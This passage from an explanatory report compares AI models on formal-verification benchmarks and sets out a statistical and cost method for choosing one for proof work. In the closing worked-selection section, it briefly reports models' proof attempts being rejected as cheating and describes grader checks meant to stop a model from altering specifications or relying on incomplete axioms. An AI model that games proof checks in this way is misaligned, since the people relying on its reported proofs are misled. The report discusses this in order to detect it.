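The programs in the benchmarks above are mostly single functions. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust projects, including an operating system and a storage system. The average task has 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 to 25 in three earlier Verus benchmarks. The program and specification are fixed, and the model writes only the proof.

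Each model ran once per task in a general coding agent. Most models also ran in an agent that Yang and colleagues built for Verus, with a limit of 20 minutes or 20 proof steps.

| Model | General coding agent | Agent built for Verus |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | not tested |

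The specialized agent helped the weaker models but lowered the scores of the stronger ones, which did better when they could explore the code and run Verus freely. Even Sonnet 4.5 got the proof right on the first try for only 3% of the tasks.

Memorization is unlikely to explain these scores. The operating system was not public when the models were trained, yet Opus 4.5 proved 93% of its tasks. Models also completed 33 proofs in an operating-system project that human experts had not yet finished.

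The tasks still include much of the experts' planning. In 460 of them, the original proof uses lemmas by the project's developers, and the model is given the statements of these lemmas and may rely on them. When Yang and colleagues removed the lemmas, Opus 4.5's success rate on these tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and its average cost reached $52 per task. Without the lemmas, it proved only 41% of the tasks from the hardest project, which manages groups of servers.

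*VeriSoftBench* (2026) has 500 proof tasks from existing Lean projects. It reports that provers had only modest success and did worse when a theorem depended on long chains of definitions. Its best result on a 100-task subset was 65 tasks solved, with Gemini 3 Pro. In October 2026, Lwin reported much higher scores on that subset. Each system could make up to eight attempts and compile each one three times.

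| System | Solved, of 100 | Solved with standard axioms only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code (extra-high effort) | 100 | 89 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code (low effort) | 96 | 89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex (low effort) | 93 | 82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Lwin's framework (low effort) | 100 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode (low effort) | 67 | 61 |

The two columns differ because some of the projects' own lemmas contain skipped proofs, and a new proof that uses such a lemma is also incomplete. The difference doesn't mean that the models cheated. A model can sometimes avoid these lemmas by finding another proof. With Lwin's framework, Opus 5 at extra-high effort solved 96 tasks under the strict rule instead of 89.

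The subset can no longer separate the best systems, but scores on it still depend heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 26 more tasks in Codex than in OpenCode at the same effort. Lwin's company developed the framework under test. Lwin did not run the other 400 tasks, so they may still be hard.

### Writing and proving a whole repository

*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., August 2026) tested whether agents could both write and verify all of a project's code. It has 43 Lean projects adapted from existing Python, Dafny, Verus and Coq code, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. The agent had 90 minutes per project and succeeded only if it proved every specification. In a second version, it received working code and had to write only the proofs.

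| Model | Code and proofs, of 43 | Proofs only, of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (extra-high effort) | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (extra-high effort) | 2 | 2 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference for GPT-5.5. The time limit also affected the ranking, because the two Claude models were often still writing proofs when it expired. A team that can leave an agent running overnight might see a smaller gap.

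GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort proved 87.3% of all the specifications when it also wrote the code. It completed 63% of the projects because its failures were concentrated in the hard ones. If its failures had been independent, it would almost never have completed a project, since projects averaged 63 specifications and 0.873⁶³ is about 0.0002. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications in a project often depended on the same few missing invariants. Successful agents first built a set of lemmas and then used them in many proofs.

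An agent that writes the code can also choose a program that is easier to verify. In five cases, agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. They proved all 250 specifications this way, compared with 201 using the original algorithms. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient. The specifications did not require efficiency, so a team that cares about speed would have to check it separately.

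Vero also lets agents report a faulty benchmark by proving that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that several specifications contradict each other. These proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed, though they can't reveal a specification that is satisfiable but wrong.

### Proving a theorem and verifying a system

Current models can produce machine-checked proofs far larger than anything in these benchmarks. Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's model, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and released it in November 2026 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*,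 November 2026). Models are also reliable on smaller problems. Lwin reports that Claude Opus 5 proved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, for an average of $4.72 each.

Verifying an existing system differs from proving a conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement mathematicians already agree on. A software team often has to write the specification first, and an error there can make the proof useless. The specification may also run to hundreds of lines about the system's particular data structures, which the model has to understand before it can start.

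Mathematical proofs can draw on Mathlib, which has hundreds of thousands of lemmas. Yang and colleagues note that the standard library of Verus has only hundreds. Many of the lemmas a Verus proof needs may therefore exist only within the project, or may not have been written yet. Rust programs also involve numbers of limited size and operations on individual bits, which seldom matter in a proof about ordinary integers.

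Many system proofs also depend on finding the right invariant. In `Max`, the invariant describes the part of the list that the loop has already read. For a program that manages servers, it may have to describe every state the system can reach. The property that the developers care about is often too weak to prove by induction over the program's steps, so the model must find and prove a stronger one. Yang and colleagues attribute Opus 4.5's failures on the server project, when it had the developers' lemmas, to the difficulty of finding such invariants.

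A model that is good at mathematics may still do poorly on programs. Kimina-Prover was the best open model of its type on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics, but solved only 34 of the 183 VERINA tasks that Sosso and colleagues considered correct. It had one attempt per task and no feedback from Lean, which explains part of the gap between it and the agents.

A theorem needs to be proved only once, but when developers edit a verified function, its proof may fail, and so may the proofs of other functions that rely on it. Opus 4.5 cost an average of $13.65 per task on VeruSAGE-Bench even with the developers' lemmas. Yang and colleagues doubt that many teams would pay tens or hundreds of dollars each time they edit a function.

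## Choosing a model for verification work

The evidence suggests that coding leaderboards only roughly predict which models write the best proofs. A verification team can use coding scores to separate strong models from weak ones and draw up a shortlist, but the scores are a poor guide to which of the leading models is best at proofs. To find that out, the team has to test the candidates on its own work.

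### The few models with both scores

Few models appear in both Aider's table and the verification benchmarks. The table below matches five of the nine models that Bursuc and colleagues tested in 2025 with their scores on Aider. Each model's rank among the five is in brackets. The Aider scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared earlier. The others come from Steel.dev (Claude Opus 4), AI Stats (GPT-5 mini) and Codesota's *GPT-5 Leads Aider Polyglot at 88%* (Claude Sonnet 4).

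| Model | Aider | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.0% (1) | 66.1% (3) | 30.9% (1) | 17.9% (1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% (2) | 55.0% (5) | 24.1% (3) | 10.9% (3) |
| Claude Opus 4 (Aider), 4.1 (proofs) | 72.0% (3) | 67.5% (1) | 24.6% (2) | 10.7% (4) |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.6% (4) | 66.9% (2) | 16.5% (5) | 5.7% (5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.0% (5) | 64.6% (4) | 19.9% (4) | 11.9% (2) |

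Spearman's formula gives the rank correlation, the measure of agreement used earlier for HumanEval+. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation ρ runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. For Verus, GPT-5 keeps its rank and the other four models each move by one place, so the sum of the squared rank differences, Σd², is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For Lean, Sonnet 4 moves by three places and three other models by one, so Σd² = 12 and ρ = 0.4. For Dafny, the squared differences are 4, 9, 4, 4 and 1, so Σd² = 22 and ρ = −0.1. Without Opus, whose versions don't match, ρ is 0.8 for Verus, 0.4 for Lean and 0 for Dafny.

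Aider's ranking thus matches the Verus ranking well, the Lean ranking moderately and the Dafny ranking not at all, but five models are too few to establish these patterns. If two rankings of five models were unrelated, there would still be a 6.7% chance (8 of the 120 possible orders) of a correlation of 0.8 or more. Even with all nine models, ρ would have to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level.

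In 2025, SWE-bench Verified would have led to a different choice than Aider. SWE-bench (2025) ran several models in the mini-swe-agent scaffold and found Claude Opus 4 ahead, GPT-5 level with Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-5 mini about five points below them. On Aider, GPT-5 led Sonnet 4 by 27 points. Aider was the better guide to Bursuc and colleagues' Verus tasks, where GPT-5 also led clearly. But on VeruSAGE-Bench, which also uses Verus, Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5 by 64% to 50% in a general coding agent, so no coding leaderboard could have predicted both results.

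The top rows of Aider's table contain no models from 2026, so a newer comparison has to use SWE-bench Verified. Five models have both a SWE-bench Verified score (from Steel.dev, Codesota or LLM Stats) and a proof score from VeriContest, where Xie and colleagues gave each model one attempt at a Verus proof.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | VeriContest proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% (1) | 12.5% (2) |
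| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6% (2) | 5.5% (5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% (3) | 13.5% (1) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.0% (4) | 6.4% (3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0% (5) | 6.2% (4) |

The Spearman rank correlation here is ρ = 0.2 (Σd² = 16). Sonnet 4.6 scored one point below DeepSeek V4 Pro on Verified but proved more than twice as many programs correct. Model developers reported most of the Verified scores themselves, using scaffolds they chose. GPT-5.5, the best model on VeriContest, is missing because OpenAI had stopped publishing Verified scores before releasing it.

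The overlap is small partly because verification has no standard benchmark. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed several for Lean and Verus since 2024, but none has been reused widely enough to become the standard. Each new benchmark comes with its own selection of models.

### Why a leaderboard can still supply a shortlist

When models differ widely in ability, those that score higher on one benchmark usually score higher on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds, such as one in coding and one in mathematics.

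Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a common cause with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight. The weights were 0.29 for Aider, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, and 0.25 for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A model that does well on one of these benchmarks therefore tends to do well on the others, as if they all drew on one general capability.

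None of the benchmarks with the largest weights involves verified code, but in VeriContest, Xie and colleagues tested ten models both on writing programs from English descriptions and on writing proofs. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.77 (Σd² = 37.5), about the same as Epoch's median. The four models that wrote the best programs were also the four best at proofs, so a team that picked four candidates by their coding scores would have picked the four best at proofs.

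Epoch points out that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. It adds that benchmarks covering a narrow range of release dates may disagree more. Epoch also had to fill in missing scores for its component analysis using the scores of similar models, which may make the common factor look stronger than it is.

The type of coding benchmark also matters. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compared the benchmark scores of ten base models with their scores on SWE-bench Verified after the later training that makes such models useful assistants. The rank correlation was 0.83 for RepoBench, the best of the existing benchmarks, but −0.39 for HumanEval, which consists of short exercises. If short exercises can fail to predict performance on other coding work, they are unlikely to predict performance on proofs.

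Besides the general factor, Epoch found a second, weaker one of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on it are good at long tasks with tools but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models had the highest scores and GPT-5 the lowest, which is why Epoch used the word "Claudiness" in the title. Verification needs both tool use and mathematical reasoning, so two models with the same general capability could differ in how well they do it.

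Epoch offers two explanations for the general factor. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that whatever improves their coding also improves their proofs. Or developers may train separately for each skill customers want, and improve all of them at the same time. In the second case, a coding rank would predict how well a model writes proofs only as long as developers kept investing in verification. Epoch thinks the second factor is slight evidence for the separate-training explanation.

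### Why it cannot choose among the leaders

Suppose a model's proof score is half its coding score, plus or minus up to 5 points for abilities that coding doesn't involve. A model that scores 30% in coding will score between 10% and 20% on proofs, and one that scores 90% will score between 40% and 50%, so the better coder always scores higher on proofs. But if the two models score 90% and 93% in coding, the better coder's expected lead on proofs is only 1.5 points, and the other abilities will often reverse it.

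Statisticians call this restriction of range. If r is the correlation over all models, and the coding scores of the candidates are only u times as spread out as those of all models, the correlation among the candidates is roughly

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

This calculation assumes a linear relationship with the same scatter at every level. If the candidates' coding scores are a fifth as spread out as those of the full set of models, Epoch's median correlation of r = 0.73 falls to r′ = 0.146/0.699 ≈ 0.21. The models' abilities are unchanged, but within this narrower group, coding scores predict proof results much less well.

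The same thing happens in VeriContest. The four models that did best on programs scored between 93.8% and 97.5%. From highest to lowest program score, they ranked 1st, 4th, 3rd and 2nd on proofs, so the correlation between the two falls from 0.77 for all ten models to 0.2 for these four. Their proof scores are also close (12.5% to 13.8%), and part of the order may be chance.

Two leading systems can also differ greatly in proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). In a version of Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index described earlier, it trailed GPT-5.5 by three points, with each model in its developer's scaffold. Ye and colleagues used the same two scaffolds and found that GPT-5.5 wrote and verified 27 of 43 Lean projects, while Opus 4.8 completed 8. The 90-minute limit contributed to the gap, but a buyer with such a limit could not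 have predicted the gap from the coding index.

Current leading models have scores just as close together on coding benchmarks. On 1 September 2026, the top eight models in Vals AI's table for SWE-bench Verified scored between 93.4% and 97.0%, all run in mini-swe-agent. They cost between $0.10 and $2.05 per task, and the cheapest came second.

### When the leaders also tie on proofs

The low VeriContest scores of May 2026 came from single attempts without access to a proof checker. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to solve the entire proof part, as they report in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026). They work at Asymptotic, which verifies Rust code for customers and has an interest in showing that its tool works. The tool translates Rust programs and their specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems for 1,007 problems. Agents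 could run Lean any number of times while they worked, and Opus 5.5 proved all of the theorems at an average cost of $1.35.

Serbanuta and colleagues then gave ten of the theorems to nine models at five levels of reasoning effort. The table lists six of the models.

| Model | Proved, low effort | Proved, maximum effort | Cost per proof, low | Cost per proof, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 10 | $3.59 | $7.97 |
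| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 10 | $2.38 | $2.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 10 | $1.20 | $3.57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 10 | $0.39 | $0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 10 | $0.44 | $1.04 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 8 | – | $0.22 |

Four of these models proved all ten theorems at every setting, but Fable 5.1 cost 9 to 17 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. Fable 5.1 leads Real-SWE, so a team that chose by that ranking would have paid the most for the same ten proofs. Ten theorems are too few to show that the four models are equally capable, since a model with a 75% chance of proving each theorem would still prove all ten about 6% of the time.

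Scores on other public verification tests are also nearing the maximum. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* reports that an off-the-shelf model in a strong scaffold proved or disproved the theorem in all 189 VERINA tasks.

Old verification scores can mislead as much as old coding scores. In 2025, models did far worse in Lean than in Verus, which might have led a team to avoid Lean. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 in Verus on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 49 within ten rounds of feedback, including 18 at the first attempt. In Lean, it proved every theorem for the 47 of these problems that were in the Lean set. The set-ups differed too much for an exact comparison, but Lean is clearly no longer out of reach.

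### What coding ranks leave out

Ordinary coding benchmarks don't test whether a model can write specifications, and a model that is good at writing programs may be bad at writing specifications. In VeriContest, GPT-5.4 mini wrote correct programs for 83.9% of the problems but correct specifications for only 7.9%. Gemini 3 Flash was far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro on programs (53% against 92%) but ahead of it on specifications (23% against 12%).

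Coding benchmarks also don't require models to write invariants and lemmas, which make up most of the work in a large proof. In the projects that agents completed on Ye and colleagues' benchmark, about 70% of the lines of proof were in helper lemmas. When agents also wrote the code, the pass rate was 84% for specifications that needed no helper lemmas and 51% for those that needed a chain of four or more. An agent has to decide early which general facts are worth proving, and a typical bug fix doesn't require that kind of planning.

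Most of the coding benchmarks let a model react to failed tests, but an error from a proof checker is different feedback because it may mean that the program is wrong, that the specification is wrong, or only that the checker needs another hint. Models differ greatly in how much they gain from this feedback. On the sample used by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 reached 48.5% after ten rounds of repair and Qwen 3.6 reached only 4.0%, although Qwen had written correct programs for 82.5% of the full set.

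Finally, proof languages are rarely used. In *What's the best programming language for coding agents?*, Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol write a decompression program in many languages from a written standard, without showing it the tests. It did worse and cost more in relatively obscure languages. The correlation between a language's popularity and the result was weak to moderate, and Luu warns that even closely related tasks can give very different results. The experiment did not test proofs, but it is a reason not to assume that a Python score carries over to Verus, which has far less public code.

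### Private and specialised tests

Some companies have built their own tests in response to the weaknesses of public leaderboards. Specific Labs built Real-SWE from code it licenses from companies, so it has an interest in showing that private code matters. In one task, the agent must repair a billing service so that each business charges the right tax and exempt customers pay none. The request reads like one from a manager, and the agent has to find the details in the code and connected services.

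Eight systems attempted each of the ten tasks eight times, so the 38.8% for the leader, Fable 5.1, comes from 80 runs. If those runs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 11 percentage points. But repeated runs of one task tend to have the same result. If a system always solved a task or always failed it, the 80 runs would give no more information than ten, and the margin would be about 30 points. The true margin is somewhere between the two, so the results are too imprecise to rank most of the eight systems.

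Four of these models also appear in the Vals AI table. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest score of the four on SWE-bench Verified and the lowest on Real-SWE, and the rank correlation between the two benchmarks is −0.4. This is weak evidence that the rankings conflict, because it comes from four models, ten tasks and different scaffolds. But it does show that someone choosing a model can't assume the rankings agree.

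JetBrains sells programming tools, including a coding agent called Junie. Its *From Leaderboards to Model Profiles* (2026) describes a private benchmark on which two models tied. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 184 steps and $2.79 per run, while Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 271 steps and $1.24. JetBrains therefore records not only whether an agent succeeded but also whether it found the problem before editing, repeated searches or changed unrelated files. A verification team could keep the same kind of record to see whether an agent strengthens an invariant after an error or keeps resubmitting nearly the same proof.

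SvelteBench tests how well models write code for Svelte, a framework for building websites. Khromov (2025), in *This AI model writes Svelte 5 code PERFECTLY*, explains that most models struggled with version 5 because their training data contained little of its new syntax. Models have the same problem with newer features of Lean. In SvelteBench, models write small components that are then run against tests, a method that Svelte Themes' *Svelte Bench* traces to HumanEval. The benchmark can show whether a model knows the new syntax, but once most models do, it will be as saturated as HumanEval. Khromov presented the benchmark in a video, so the motive was probably to attract viewers rather than to sell a model.

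*SWE-Proof* (2026) is closer to the needs of a verification team. It takes fixes to real GitHub issues and replaces the hidden tests with a formal specification. A fix counts only if it comes with a proof that it is correct for every allowed input. The benchmark combines tasks like those of SWE-bench with grading like that of VeriContest. A team still can't predict from its scores how well a model will work with the team's own definitions and lemmas.

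### A worked selection

Suppose a company has a storage service written in Rust and verified with Verus. It has chosen two candidate models, A and B, based on coding leaderboards and recent verification results. It now needs to find out which will prove more of its code for a reasonable price.

The team picks 80 past changes from its version history that required a new or repaired proof. It restores the code as it was before each proof, keeping the program and its specification. It removes any lemmas the engineers wrote for that proof, because they would give the model much of the plan. It also removes the later history so that an agent can't look up the answer. The sample should include proofs that broke when somebody edited a function. Engineers constantly have to repair such proofs, and Ye and colleagues list this work among the tasks that benchmarks don't yet cover.

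Both models run in the scaffold the team will use, with the same version of Verus and the same limits, for example one hour and $10 per task. The limits should match real use, since a different time limit might have changed the result for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Reasoning effort needs a separate trial. When Serbanuta and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 ten of their most expensive theorems, it gave up on all ten within about two minutes at low effort but proved them all at the two highest settings.

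The grader must make sure that the model has proved the original claim. It copies only the new proof into a fresh version of the project, which discards any change to the program or specification, and then runs Verus with `--no-cheating`. A team using Lean would compare the theorem with the original and list the axioms it depends on. Serbanuta and colleagues require an exact match, allow only Lean's three standard axioms and check every accepted proof again in a clean copy. These checks are necessary even with the best models. In Ye and colleagues' test, the grader had rejected GPT-5.5's attempt as cheating for 14% of the specifications it left unproved.

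If the models will also write specifications, the team should test that ability separately. An engineer can prepare a few negative tests for each function, but someone still has to read the specification. Of the 1,007 specifications that Serbanuta and colleagues translated, tests could validate only 658, and an AI agent reviewed the rest, some only by sampling.

Suppose both models solve 46 of the 80 tasks and both fail 15. Of the other 19, A alone solves 14 and B alone solves 5, so A solves 60 in total and B solves 51. McNemar's test, described earlier, treats these 19 tasks as coin tosses. Of the 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible sequences, 16,664 give B five or fewer. Doubling this to allow for an equally large lead by B gives p = 33,328/524,288 ≈ 0.064, just short of significance. If A instead of B had solved one more of the 19, making the split 15 to 4, p would be 0.019.

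These two results don't contradict each other. A 14–5 split still favours A, and a test this small often misses real differences. If A truly won 70% of disagreements, a test with 19 disagreements would give a significant result only about 28% of the time. With 160 tasks and the same proportions, the split would be 28 to 10 and p would be about 0.005.

Comparing more models requires stronger evidence for each difference. Four models make six pairs, and under the Holm correction the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/6 ≈ 0.008. A 16–3 split (p = 0.004) would meet that threshold, but a 15–4 split would not. Liu and colleagues, whose advice is also meant for companies' internal tests, recommend deciding in advance which comparisons to make and reporting p-values both with and without the correction.

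The cost per accepted proof is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of accepted proofs. If A costs $3.00 per task and completes 60 of 80 proofs, while B costs $1.20 per task and completes 51, then A costs $240/60 = $4.00 per accepted proof and B costs $96/51 ≈ $1.88. This measure leaves out the cost of having an engineer finish the failed proofs. If that takes $200 worth of work per task, A's 20 failures bring its total to $4,240 and B's 29 failures bring its total to $5,896. A's nine extra proofs save $1,800 in engineering work, far more than the extra $144 spent on the model.

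The team can also use both models, because the proof checker will show which tasks B has failed. Running B first and then A on the 29 remaining tasks would cost $96 + $87 = $183 and yield 65 proofs, at $2.82 each. Adding the engineers' work on the last 15 tasks brings the total to $3,183, which is less than with either model alone. Failed tasks tend to use more of the budget, so the saving would be somewhat smaller.

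Serbanuta and colleagues tried this on all 1,325 theorems. GPT-6 Luna proved 1,146, and Opus 5.5 proved the other 179. The recorded cost was $643, compared with $1,792 for Opus alone, although the cost of some Luna sessions was not recorded. The median proof took 32 minutes instead of 3, partly because of abandoned attempts and technical interruptions. The delay would matter to an engineer waiting for a proof, though it may not in an overnight run.

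The 80 tasks will become less useful over time. Engineers will adjust the scaffold until it does well on them, and the code may end up in a model's training data if the company publishes it or a provider trains on its customers' data. Tasks that every candidate solves also stop helping to compare them. The team could replace the oldest 20 tasks every few months with recent proof work. Whenever it considers a new model, it should rerun the current one on the same tasks, because scores from different task sets aren't comparable.
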